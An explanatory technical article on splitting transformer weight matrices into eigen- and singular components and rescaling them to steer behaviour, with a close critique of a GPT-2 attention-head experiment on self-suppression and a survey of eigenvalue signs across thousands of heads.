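# Steering model behaviour by rescaling components of weight matrices, and what it shows about cause and function

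## Weight matrices, their components and what rescaling does

Training a neural network produces a set of weight matrices, tables of numbers that stay fixed whenever the network runs. There are several ways to write such a matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, called its components. A researcher can multiply one or more components by a chosen number, add the components back together and put the new matrix into the network without retraining. If a rescaled component affects some behaviour, that behaviour may strengthen, weaken, disappear or reverse. Researchers make such edits to control models and to find out what particular components do.

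At each step of the network, a weight matrix W turns a list of numbers, the activation vector x, into a new vector Wx. Each entry of Wx is a weighted sum of the entries of x. If W is the sum of two matrices, Wx is the sum of the vectors that the two would produce separately. Changing one component of W therefore changes only that component's term in Wx. The effects of the components are less cleanly separated further on, because later steps of the network are not linear.

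### The residual stream and the two attention products

The main examples are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. Each layer adds its output to that vector, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. They alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately and consist of weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and the logits determine the probabilities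 of the next token.

An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side and add their results to the stream. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the stream has 768 dimensions, and each layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions. A head has four matrices: Q, K and V, which map 768 numbers to 64, and O, which maps 64 back to 768. For tokens i and j with vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, the head computes

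attention score: sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ

output at token i: hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(OV)xⱼ

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Between the two lines the softmax function exponentiates the scores in a row and divides by their total, which gives attention weights aᵢⱼ that are positive and sum to 1. (GPT-2 also divides the scores by 8 first, a constant that makes no difference to the argument.)

Q and K affect the result only through the query–key product QᵀK, which sets how strongly one token attends to another. O and V affect it only through the output–value product OV, which sets what an attended token contributes. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one records the attention weights and holds them fixed, the rest of an attention-only model is linear, so the two products can be studied separately. Both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but the rank of each, meaning the number of independent directions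 it can act on, is at most 64 because everything passes through the head's 64 dimensions.

The formula is slightly more complicated in real models because a normalisation step rescales the stream before each layer. Many newer models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the transformation depend on the tokens' positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). In these models, no single fixed query–key product covers every pair of positions.

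### Three ways to split a matrix

An eigenvector of a square matrix W is a direction p that W only scales, so that Wp = λp, where λ is the eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue reverses the direction. If the eigenvectors pᵢ form a basis, W is the sum of the terms λᵢpᵢqᵢᵀ, where the qᵢᵀ are the rows of the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the pᵢ. Eigenvalues can also be complex, because some real matrices turn every direction. For example, a quarter-turn of the plane has eigenvalues i and −i. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs like this one, and an edit must scale both members of a pair by the same factor to keep the matrix real.

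The singular value decomposition exists for any matrix, square or not. It writes W as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the input directions vᵢ are perpendicular to one another and so are the output directions uᵢ. Each term measures how much of the input lies along vᵢ, multiplies that by the singular value σᵢ and produces a vector along uᵢ. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies the decomposition to heads of the image–text model CLIP, describes the three parts as the direction a head reads from, the direction it writes to and the strength of the link. (It labels the left vectors as inputs, where the notation here has the right ones; conventions differ between papers.)

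Singular values are never negative, because a singular vector can absorb any minus sign. For example, −3uvᵀ is the same matrix as 3(−u)vᵀ. Eigenvalues can be negative, because an eigenvector serves as both input and output, so reversing it reverses both sides and leaves the sign of λ unchanged. A singular value therefore doesn't show whether a component preserves or reverses its input, which depends on the angle between u and v. Loose terminology can obscure this difference. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog analysis still marked as work in progress, uses "eigenvalues" to mean squared singular values, which can't be negative whatever the head does.

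Applying the decomposition to the query–key product gives one set of directions for queries and another for keys. *SVD-Attention* (2026) notes that the two sets generally differ. Each component adds σ(u·xᵢ)(v·xⱼ) to the score. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares this to a key and a lock, since the component contributes only if both tokens overlap with their respective directions. The contribution is negative when the two overlaps have opposite signs.

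A third split applies to any square matrix. The symmetric part, S = (W + Wᵀ)/2, is unchanged when rows and columns swap, and the skew-symmetric part, N = (W − Wᵀ)/2, changes sign. For a query–key product, S holds the part of the score that is the same whether token i attends to j or j to i, and N holds the difference between the two directions. N contributes nothing when a token attends to itself: xᵀNx equals its own negative, so it must be zero. S always has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, which gives

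xᵀWx = xᵀSx = Σᵢ λᵢ(pᵢ·x)²

The squares cannot be negative, so only negative eigenvalues of S can lower a token's score with itself. The GPT-2 experiment in *The self hating attention head* builds on this identity.

How much the symmetric part leaves out depends on the model. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) found that training gives encoder-only models, which see the text on both sides of a token, symmetric query–key structure. In decoder-only models such as GPT-2, which predict the next token, training instead produces directional structure, with a few columns of very large norm. The symmetric part of a rank-64 matrix can also have rank up to 128, so editing its eigenvalues may produce a matrix that no longer factors into a Q and a K of the original size. Rescaling singular components avoids this problem because it never raises the rank.

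Components are also not always well defined. If two singular values are equal, rotating their directions together within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition. If the values are only close, a small change to the matrix mixes the directions. This matters for GPT-2, where most heads have fairly flat spectra, near what random matrices would give, and the largest squared singular value is typically about four times the smallest (*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*). The strongest component is therefore only about twice as strong as the weakest, with 62 others in between, so a group of components with similar singular values is better defined than any one of them.

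### The edit, worked by hand

Call the chosen components C₁, C₂ and so on, and the scale factor α. The edited matrix is

W′ = W + (α − 1)(C₁ + C₂ + …)

Setting α = 1 leaves the weight matrix unchanged, and setting α = 0 removes the components. Values above 1 amplify them, and values below 0 reverse their sign.

Take the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). It is symmetric, with eigenvalue 3 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue −1 along (1, −1). The components are

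3 × ½ × [1 1; 1 1] = [1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5]

−1 × ½ × [1 −1; −1 1] = [−0.5 0.5; 0.5 −0.5]

with a semicolon between rows, and they add up to [1 2; 2 1]. The singular values are 3 and 1, the same numbers without the sign. Now suppose that this is a query–key product and that the context holds two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each token scores 1 with itself and 2 with the other, so this tiny head favours the other token. Rescaling the negative component gives:

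| α | Edited matrix | Score with itself | Score with the other | Attention weight on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [0.5 2.5; 2.5 0.5] | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| 1 (no edit) | [1 2; 2 1] | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 0 | [1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5] | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| −1 | [2 1; 1 2] | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |

The scores change linearly with α, but the attention weights do not, because softmax normalises them to a fixed total across positions. Removing the component eliminates the preference, and reversing it makes each token attend most to itself. The edit also unintentionally changes the score with the other token, since a component rarely affects only one entry.

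Now use the same matrix as an ordinary map from input to output. The input (1, 1) gives (3, 3) at every α, since it has no overlap with (1, −1). The input (1, −1) gives (−1, 1) before the edit, (−2, 2) at α = 2, (0, 0) at α = 0 and (1, −1) at α = −1. For a singular component the general rule is

W′x − Wx = (α − 1) σ (v·x) u

The change is always along u, and its size and sign depend on the input's projection onto v. The same holds for the output–value product, where the head's output changes by the sum of these changes over the attended tokens, each multiplied by its attention weight.

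### Rescaling a component and adding a steering vector

Activation steering, a better-known way to alter a model without retraining, adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both weight edits and activation steering with one formula. A layer computes Wh + b, where h is its input and b is a constant vector called the bias. A weight edit of strength m changes the output by mΔW·h, which varies with h. A steering vector changes it by mΔb, which is the same for every input, so it is equivalent to changing the bias.

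The worked example shows how much a steering vector and a weight edit can differ. Suppose we add the steering vector (1, −1) to every output of the unedited matrix. For the input (1, −1), the result is (0, 0), the same as removing the negative component. For (1, 1), the steering vector shifts the output from (3, 3) to (4, 2), while the weight edit leaves it unchanged. For (−1, 1), the original output is (1, −1), which the weight edit reduces to (0, 0) and the steering vector doubles to (2, −2). Testing only the first input would therefore not distinguish the two interventions.

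*Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering vectors into rank-one weight edits, calls such edits "input-selective" for this reason. Activation steering can also be input-selective if the added vector depends on the input. Adding (α − 1)σ(v·x)u to the activations at the matrix's output, for example, has the same effect as rescaling the component by α. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) takes an intermediate approach, multiplying a whole activation vector by a learned number, which strengthens, weakens or reverses whatever is already there. At the output of a matrix without a bias, this is the same as scaling all the matrix's components by that number.

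*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally compares steering activations with changing weights, allowing the added vector to depend on the activation. For small changes to an MLP, steering its input has nearly the same effect as altering its weights, except for one term that comes from the MLP's output matrix. Steering after the MLP can account for that term. But neither method can in general do everything the other does. A layer's output is x + W₂F(x), where x is what the residual stream already carried and F(x) holds the MLP's internal features. Changing W₂ leaves the x term untouched, whereas steering the sum acts on both terms together.

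### Where the idea came from

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to look for heads that copy. They studied small transformers without MLPs and combined the output–value product with the embedding and unembedding matrices, so that it mapped tokens to tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, such a matrix has some 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, so they summarised it with its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted group of tokens raises its own logits when the head attends to it. Random matrices should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the largest entries.

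"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" does not treat positive eigenvalues as proof of copying. Unless a matrix is symmetric, its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular, so a token can lower its own logit even when all the eigenvalues are positive. For example, the matrix [4 3; −2 −1] has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the second token's effect on itself is −1. The paper also carries a correction that shows how easily eigenvalues and singular values get confused. Its software computed a matrix norm, which depends on singular values, using a shortcut that is valid for eigenvalues. The shortcut relies on AB and BA having the same eigenvalues, but their singular values can differ. The error affected one diagram and hid some of the interaction between heads.

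Later work still uses the eigenvalue summary. *An induction head in disguise* divides the sum of the eigenvalues' real parts by the sum of their magnitudes, so a head with only positive eigenvalues would score 1. It picks out one of 24 heads, which scores 0.615. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* interprets negative signs as well, finding that the largest eigenvalues of heads that map a word to its opposite have a negative real part.

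In 2022, Millidge and Black asked whether people can interpret the singular vectors of a transformer's weight matrices. The usual method is to multiply a singular vector by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens with the highest values. If the list were "fire, flame, burning", the direction would seem to be about fire. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applied this method to output–value products in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B to investigate heads thought to support factual recall.

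A readable word list does not explain why the model's own concepts should line up with singular vectors, which have to be perpendicular whatever the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, note that earlier studies mostly relied on this alignment without explaining it. They trained a toy model with 20 known features in 10 dimensions and one attention head. The head had to attend whenever the query token contained one particular feature and the key token contained another. After training, the query–key product had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors matched the two features. With 20 such pairs among 100 features, all the pairs still aligned. For a single pair, they prove that alignment is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions. When the features are correlated, the singular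 vectors are versions of them corrected for the correlation, and may point in different directions from the features themselves. The true features of GPT-2 and Pythia are unknown, so the evidence there is indirect. Attention scores in these models break down into few singular components, as alignment would predict.

Rescaling a component is a more direct test than reading it, since rescaling changes the component and leaves the rest of the matrix alone. Whether such an edit controls the behaviour, and what else it changes, is a separate question from whether its success shows what the component is for. Stoehr and colleagues argue that an effective intervention may be necessary for believing that a behaviour is located in a particular place, but it is not sufficient, because an intervention somewhere else might have worked just as well.

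## The experiment on one GPT-2 attention head

In 2025 Migliarini ran a test of this kind on GPT-2 small and published it online as *The self hating attention head*. The head is L1H5 (layer 1, head 5, both counted from zero), in the second of the model's 12 layers. It links words of the same kind, so "cat" attends to "dog". This is unremarkable in itself, because related words tend to have similar embeddings and a head can find them by matching similar vectors. But L1H5 does not make "dog" attend mostly to "dog". One would expect a head that matches similar vectors to do so, because a word is more similar to itself than to any other word.

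Migliarini traced the missing self-attention to negative eigenvalues in the symmetric part of the head's query–key product, then rescaled those eigenvalues to see whether the self-attention would return. The work was a short capstone project for ARENA 5.0, a training programme in AI alignment engineering. Most of it describes the head, and the edit is covered in a few lines of code and a plot.

### Three rules and a score

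Migliarini examined attention patterns over hundreds of sequences and summarised the head's behaviour in three rules. A token attends to other tokens of its own category. It does not attend to itself or to other copies of itself. If the text contains no other member of the category, the token attends to the special token that marks the start, since its attention has to go somewhere. The rules held for colours, months, days of the week, numbers and names, and even for verbs and logical operators. An earlier survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small had described L1H5 more loosely, as dealing with succession or pairs, and marked it as one of the few heads that might have a single role.

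The test prompt consists of the start token and fifteen shuffled items from four categories, which are colours, animals, moods and numbers. It begins "blue sad cat purple purple 24". GPT-2 lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the rules give a definite prediction at every position. The second "purple" should attend to "blue" and ignore itself and the "purple" before it. No other mood word comes before "sad", so it should attend to the start token. Migliarini wrote these predictions into a mask M, a table with a 1 where attention should go and a 0 everywhere else.

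The mask gives a score for any head:

P(q) = Σₖ M(q,k) A(q,k)

L = (1/n) Σ −ln P(q), summed over the n query tokens

A(q,k) is the attention weight that token q places on token k, so P(q) is the share of q's attention that goes where the rules predict. The term −ln P(q) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the ideal split, with all attention inside the mask, to the actual split, with P(q) inside and 1 − P(q) outside. A token adds 0 to the sum if all its attention goes where the rules predict, 0.11 if 90% does, 0.69 if 50% does and 2.30 if 10% does. Lower scores are better, and a few tokens with very low P(q) can dominate the average.

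Migliarini computed the score for every head in GPT-2 small, and L1H5 was an outlier with a uniquely low value. Migliarini built the mask by watching this head, so a low score was expected, but the comparison does show that no other head in the model fits the pattern as closely. Attention that leaks from "purple" to itself worsens the score exactly as much as attention that leaks to "cat", so a worse score would not show whether self-suppression or the grouping by category had failed.

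### What reaches the head

Four components write to the residual stream before layer 1: the token embedding, the position embedding, the first attention layer and the first MLP. Migliarini tested each by mean ablation, which removes token-specific information by replacing a component's output with its average across tokens. If the category score then rises, L1H5 depends on that component.

Only the token embedding and the first MLP turned out to matter. Ablating the position embedding or the first attention layer had almost no effect. Migliarini concluded that a simple table can stand in for everything the head receives:

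E = W_E + MLP₀(W_E)

W_E is the table of token embeddings and MLP₀ is the first MLP, so E holds one vector per vocabulary item and can be computed without running the model on a text.

The first attention layer is the only component before L1H5 that can move information between tokens. If its output makes no difference, the head receives practically the same vector for every "purple", whatever text surrounds it. When the current token is "purple", the head therefore gives nearly the same score to an earlier "purple" as to the current one, which explains why it avoids both. The result also counts against a simpler explanation that the head uses position to skip the current token.

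It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary text. The prompt is a shuffled list, so word order and neighbouring words carry almost no information about category. An ablation on this prompt would not detect a contribution that the first attention layer makes only in real sentences, for instance when context determines a word's meaning.

With E in hand, Migliarini computed the score between every pair of tokens in the vocabulary:

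score map = E W Eᵀ

where W is the query–key product. For hand-picked groups of words the map showed what the prompts had shown. Scores were high between different members of a category and low on the diagonal, where a token meets itself. The ten tokens that "red" scored highest with were all versions of green, blue, yellow and white. Neither "red" nor any variant of it, such as "RED", was among them. In the same way, "east" does not attend to "East", "Eastern" or "eastern", so the suppression covers different spellings of a word and close derivatives as well as exact copies.

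Migliarini ran two further checks that were not limited to the hand-picked groups. The first applied the Leiden algorithm, a method for finding communities in a network, to the map for about 3,000 common English tokens, and the resulting clusters were groups of related words. The second plotted the average score of token pairs against the cosine similarity of their vectors. The score peaked at a similarity of about 0.95 and fell between there and 1, the value for identical directions. Most pairs have similarities between 0.6 and 0.9, so there is relatively little data near the peak and its exact position is uncertain.

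### From the score map to negative eigenvalues

An explanation has to account for why a token x scores highest with a relative y, lower with itself, and lowest with an unrelated token z. To find which part of W produces this ordering, Migliarini split W into its symmetric part S and its skew-symmetric part N and computed a score map from each.

S on its own reproduced the full pattern, and N had a negligible effect. This follows partly from the algebra, since N contributes nothing when a token is paired with itself or an identical copy. For pairs of different tokens, it is an empirical finding. Migliarini supports it by reporting that the scores from N have a much smaller overall size, and that the largest singular value of N is 1.3473, against 1.8611 for S. The singular values show that N is the smaller part, but they are weak evidence that it is negligible, because 1.3473 is still 72% of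 1.8611. The stronger evidence is that S reproduces the pattern without N.

A token's score with itself is Σᵢ λᵢ(pᵢ·x)², so only negative eigenvalues of S can lower it. Migliarini reported that 33 of the 64 eigenvalues were negative and proposed that these cause the self-suppression. The post calls the corresponding eigenvectors "suppressive directions".

O'Desky (2026) points out in *On attention heads and bilinear forms* that the count covers only the 64 eigenvalues of largest magnitude, and proves that S has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. The symmetric part of nearly any head built in the standard way has equal numbers of each, so negative eigenvalues do not distinguish L1H5 from heads in which tokens attend freely to themselves.

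The hypothesis also covers only half of the behaviour. The head must lower the self-score without lowering the scores between relatives too. The score between two different tokens is

xᵀSy = Σᵢ λᵢ(pᵢ·x)(pᵢ·y)

Here a negative λᵢ lowers the score if x and y lie on the same side of pᵢ, and raises it if they lie on opposite sides. For L1H5 to show its pattern, related tokens should agree along the directions with positive eigenvalues and differ along those with negative ones. The positive directions would roughly encode "is a colour" and the negative ones "which colour". So the explanation depends on where the token vectors lie relative to the eigenvectors, which can't be determined by counting the signs of the eigenvalues.

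There is nevertheless a good reason to think that negative eigenvalues are necessary. If S had none, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality would give

(xᵀSy)² ≤ (xᵀSx)(yᵀSy)

and the score between x and y could not exceed both of their self-scores. "Red" might score higher with "blue" than with itself, for example because the vector for "blue" was longer. But then "blue" could not also score higher with "red" than with itself. In L1H5 such preferences run both ways, and a symmetric score map without negative eigenvalues cannot produce that.

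### The edit

Migliarini then tested the hypothesis by changing the eigenvalues. The procedure decomposes S, multiplies every negative eigenvalue by α, leaves the positive ones alone, rebuilds the matrix as

S′ = S + (α − 1) Σ λᵢpᵢpᵢᵀ, summed over the negative λᵢ

and finally computes a new score map, E S′ Eᵀ. The prediction is that α above 1 strengthens self-suppression and α below 1 weakens it.

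The published plot uses three settings: α = 1.1, which makes the negative eigenvalues 10% stronger; α = 0, which removes them; and α = −0.5, which makes them positive at half their original size. As α fell from 1.1 to −0.5, tokens scored higher with themselves, so the diagonal of the map grew more intense. The blocks of high scores between related words remained visible at all three settings.

Migliarini describes this as "direct causal control" over whether tokens attend to themselves, with the semantic clustering preserved. The post's conclusion uses the more cautious phrase "possible causal link between spectral structure and function", which fits the evidence better.

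### The same edit in two dimensions

Let S be the matrix with 1 and −1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes, and the negative eigenvalue belongs to the second. Take three tokens:

- x = (1, 0.5)
- y = (1, −0.5), from the same category as x
- z = (0, 1), from a different category

The first coordinate represents membership in the category, which includes x and y but not z. The second distinguishes x from y. After the edit multiplies the negative eigenvalue by α, the score of x with itself is 1 − 0.25α, its score with y is 1 + 0.25α, and its score with z is −0.5α. The last column shows the softmax of these three scores.

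| α | x with itself | x with y | x with z | Attention weight of x on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.725 | 1.275 | −0.55 | 0.33 |
| 1 (no edit) | 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.5 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| −0.5 | 1.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Without the edit, the three scores are in the order that L1H5 requires, with the relative first, the token itself second and the unrelated token last. The negative component lowers x's score with itself by 0.25. It also raises x's score with y by 0.25, because x and y lie on opposite sides of the second axis. At α = 0 both effects vanish, and x scores the same with itself as with y. At α = −0.5 the effects reverse, and x scores higher with itself than with y.

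In the example, lowering α from 1 to −0.5 also raises the score with the unrelated token z from −0.5 to 0.25. The lead of y over z shrinks from 1.75 to 0.625, though y stays ahead at every setting in the table and would fall behind only if α went below about −1.33. A plot of such a map would still show a bright block for the category, and a reader could fairly say that the clustering had survived. Whether anything similar happens in L1H5 depends on how its token vectors lie along the negative directions. Finding out would require measuring the gap between related and unrelated pairs at each setting, and Migliarini's plot does not include that measurement.

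If we multiply the positive eigenvalue, 1, by a factor β and leave the −1 unchanged, the score of x with itself becomes β − 0.25 and its score with its relative y becomes β + 0.25. The score with y stays 0.5 higher whatever β is, so in this toy case only the negative eigenvalue controls which score is higher. Real relatives will not agree perfectly along every positive direction, so the effects of positive and negative eigenvalues would be less cleanly separated in GPT-2.

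### Limits of the experiment

Migliarini recomputed a table of scores from E and S′, leaving out the skew-symmetric part, but never ran the edited head inside GPT-2. As written, the formula also omits the normalisation before the layer and the constant bias terms that GPT-2 adds to queries and keys. The table contains scores, not the attention weights that the head's output depends on.

That matters particularly for the third rule, which says that L1H5 attends to the start token when a word has no relatives in the text. In that case, the start token must outscore the word itself. A small increase in the self-score might leave nearly all the attention on the start token, and a larger one might shift it abruptly. The brightness of the diagonal does not show which of these happens, and the post does not explain in terms of eigenvalues why the start token attracts attention.

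Migliarini also shows the outcome of the edit only visually. He used a numerical measure, the category score, to choose the head and test its inputs, but does not report it for any value of α. Separate numbers for attention to self, to relatives and to unrelated words would have been more useful still, because the category score combines attention to self with attention to unrelated words. The evidence for strengthening the behaviour is especially weak because it comes from a single setting only 10% above the trained value. In the two-dimensional example, that setting lowers the self-score from 0.75 to 0.725, a change that would be hard to see in a plot.

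It is also unclear how many eigenvalues the edit changed. The published code scales every negative eigenvalue in its list, but the reported count refers to a list of 64. If the list held only the 64 largest eigenvalues, the edit changed 33 negative ones, and the rebuilt matrix dropped the 64 smaller eigenvalues. If the list also held the smaller ones, the edit changed 64 negative eigenvalues. The smaller eigenvalues contribute less, so the maps may look much the same either way, but someone repeating the experiment would have to choose between the two versions.

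The most important omission is that Migliarini reports no matched random control and no edit of the positive eigenvalues. Without these comparisons, the brighter diagonal is hard to interpret. Lowering α adds a positive multiple of pᵢpᵢᵀ for each negative eigenvalue, and adding a positive multiple of rrᵀ for any direction r raises the self-score of every token that overlaps with r. A random edit of the same size would therefore also brighten the diagonal, though perhaps by a different amount.

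A random edit should affect the scores between related tokens differently from an edit to the negative eigenvectors. Averaged over many random directions, a random edit raises each pair's score in proportion to the dot product of the two tokens' vectors. For two tokens whose vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the score between them would rise 90% as much as each self-score, and the preference for related tokens would barely change. If the negative eigenvectors separate the members of a category, rescaling them should change the self-scores far more than the scores between related tokens. The hypothesis might well pass this test, but showing that requires measuring the change in both kinds of score, for the eigenvectors and for random directions.

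Migliarini does not report whether the edit changes the text that GPT-2 produces or its next-token probabilities, and does not examine the head's output–value product. Running the edit in the model would take extra work, because S′ can have too high a rank to split back into the head's Q and K. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) handles a similar problem in image–text models by projecting the edited product back onto the query weights alone. One could also overwrite the head's scores while the model runs. With either method, one could check whether GPT-2 predicts different words when "dog" attends to itself.

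## Negative eigenvalues in every attention head

In the September 2026 reply to Migliarini, O'Desky proved that the symmetric part of nearly every head has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and surveyed the eigenvalues of thousands of trained heads. This balance holds whatever the head does, even before training, which limits what a count of negative eigenvalues can explain and what one can learn by rescaling them.

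### Why the signs balance

The reason is easiest to see in a head with one dimension instead of 64. Its query–key product is a single component σuvᵀ, with σ positive and u and v of length 1. If t stands for u·v, the symmetric part has two nonzero eigenvalues:

σ(1 + t)/2, along u + v

−σ(1 − t)/2, along u − v

When u and v are perpendicular, t is 0 and the eigenvalues are 0.5σ and −0.5σ. When they nearly coincide, with t = 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95σ and −0.05σ. Training can make the negative eigenvalue very small, but it is zero only if u and v are identical.

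Now take a head with n dimensions in a residual stream with N. A token's score with itself is xᵀSx = (Qx)·(Kx), and expanding the squares confirms that

4(Qx)·(Kx) = |Qx + Kx|² − |Qx − Kx|²

Qx + Kx and Qx − Kx each have n entries, and every entry is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The right-hand side is therefore a sum of n squares minus another sum of n squares. The eigenvalues of S give another such expression, Σᵢ λᵢ(pᵢ·x)², with a plus sign for each positive eigenvalue and a minus sign for each negative one. By Sylvester's law of inertia, any two such expressions for the same quantity have the same number of plus signs and the same number of minus signs, as long as the weighted sums inside the squares are linearly independent. So S has n positive eigenvalues, n negative ones and N − 2n equal to zero. O'Desky's main proof reaches the same result by comparing ranks.

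The independence condition requires the n rows of Q and the n rows of K to be linearly independent together, which is possible only if N is at least 2n. Matrices with random entries satisfy it with probability 1. It fails when queries and keys share one matrix, because Qx − Kx is then zero for every x and no negative squares remain. In GPT-2 small, N is 768, well above the minimum of 128. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* also reports that the largest singular value of each Q and K in this model is less than 1,000 times the smallest, so each matrix individually has full rank.

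The result also holds for models with rotary position embeddings, which have a different query–key product for each distance between tokens. Rotating the queries mixes the rows of Q but does not change the space they span, so if the condition holds at one distance, it holds at all of them.

For GPT-2 small this gives 128 nonzero eigenvalues per head, 64 of each sign. Since 33 of the 64 largest in magnitude in L1H5 are negative, the 64 smaller ones must consist of 31 negative and 33 positive eigenvalues. Migliarini's count therefore reflects the eigenvalues' relative sizes, with the larger half splitting almost evenly by sign. If the negative eigenvalues of L1H5 had been much larger in magnitude than the positive ones, the list would have contained few positive ones.

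### The survey of 9,512 heads

O'Desky computed the eigenvalues for every head in fourteen decoder-only language models, from a 6-layer Pythia model with 48 heads to Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters and 1,280 heads. The models encode position in three ways. All 9,512 heads had 2n nonzero eigenvalues, half of them negative, so no trained head in the survey fell into the exceptional case.

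The sizes of the eigenvalues also follow a pattern, though the theorem does not require it. For each head, O'Desky separately sorted the positive eigenvalues and the absolute values of the negative ones from largest to smallest, and found that the second list was close to a constant multiple of the first. The median error of this approximation was 13%, and for 80% of the heads it lay between 5% and 33%. O'Desky has no full explanation for this pattern.

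Heads fall into three types according to that ratio. In positive-heavy heads (O'Desky's Type I₊) the positive eigenvalues are larger in size, in negative-heavy heads (Type I₋) the negative ones are larger, and in matched heads (Type II) the two lists are nearly equal. A head counts as matched if the squared difference between the lists is at most 2% of their total squared size. If the lists were exactly proportional, the negative eigenvalues in a matched head could be between about 0.82 and 1.22 times the size of the positive ones.

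| Model | Heads | Positive-heavy | Matched | Negative-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 36.8% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 64.3% | 22.6% | 13.1% |
| OPT-13B | 1,600 | 75.7% | 6.0% | 18.3% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 960 | 23.2% | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,280 | 36.8% | 53.8% | 9.5% |
| All fourteen models | 9,512 | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% |

GPT-2 small has an unusually large share of negative-heavy heads, 42 of its 144. O'Desky does not give the type of L1H5, but the near-even split of its 64 largest eigenvalues suggests that it is matched. Even if it were negative-heavy, 41 other heads would be too, and none of them fits Migliarini's category pattern as closely.

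### What training changes

Training cannot change the number of negative eigenvalues except in exceptional cases, but it changes their sizes and directions. In a randomly initialised head, the positive and negative eigenvalues have similar sizes, and the symmetric and skew-symmetric parts are about equally large. Trained heads tend to be more symmetric, with between 76% and 99% of the heads in each of O'Desky's models exceeding the random average. *The underlying structures of self-attention* offers a theoretical reason for such a tendency in models that read text in both directions, but O'Desky regards it as unexplained in decoder-only models.

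In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) compared each GPT-2 head with random matrices that had the same singular values but randomly chosen singular directions. Of the 144 heads, 141 differed clearly from their random counterparts on at least one of two measures of directional structure. Since the singular values were the same, the difference must come from how the head's input and output directions line up. Li also followed two Pythia models through 22 saved checkpoints each. All their heads started at the random values on these measures and moved away from them during training.

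A different architecture would give the eigenvalues different signs. Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, trained language models in which the table of scores for a text is a skew-symmetric matrix minus a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. This design ensures that the symmetric part of the table has only negative eigenvalues and that every token has a negative score with itself in every head. A researcher could mistake those eigenvalues for a learned mechanism of self-suppression, when they follow from the architecture. The negative eigenvalues of ordinary heads call for the same caution, although the design of those heads fixes only the number of negative eigenvalues.

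### Summaries that weigh eigenvalues by size

Some researchers read suppression or matching from the full query–key product instead of its symmetric part. The theorem does not apply to the full matrix. In the one-dimensional example, σuvᵀ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, σt, which can have either sign. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a tiny model with two heads to pick out the one of two names that was not repeated. Each head's score was the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of their magnitudes. One head scored −0.06. The other scored −0.65 because of a single eigenvalue near −17.5, and Adhikari interpreted this as strong suppression.

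Counting the positive and negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part would have missed this difference. Each head has 4 dimensions and the model has a vocabulary of 8 tokens, so both symmetric parts generically have 4 positive and 4 negative eigenvalues. Adhikari did not rescale the large negative eigenvalue, so its role in suppression is an interpretation of the weights. Elhage and colleagues used a similar summary to check that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, match identical tokens. They adopted it as a working definition but were not confident it was the best one.

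There is better evidence that size-weighted summaries reflect how tokens score against themselves. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, Li found a correlation of 0.96 between the share of eigenvalue magnitude that is positive and the degree to which tokens match themselves in a score map built from the embeddings. Some of this correlation, too, follows from algebra, because if token vectors were spread evenly in all directions, their average self-score would be proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues. An average over the vocabulary also cannot show whether "red" scores higher with "blue" than with itself, because that depends on the particular pair of tokens.

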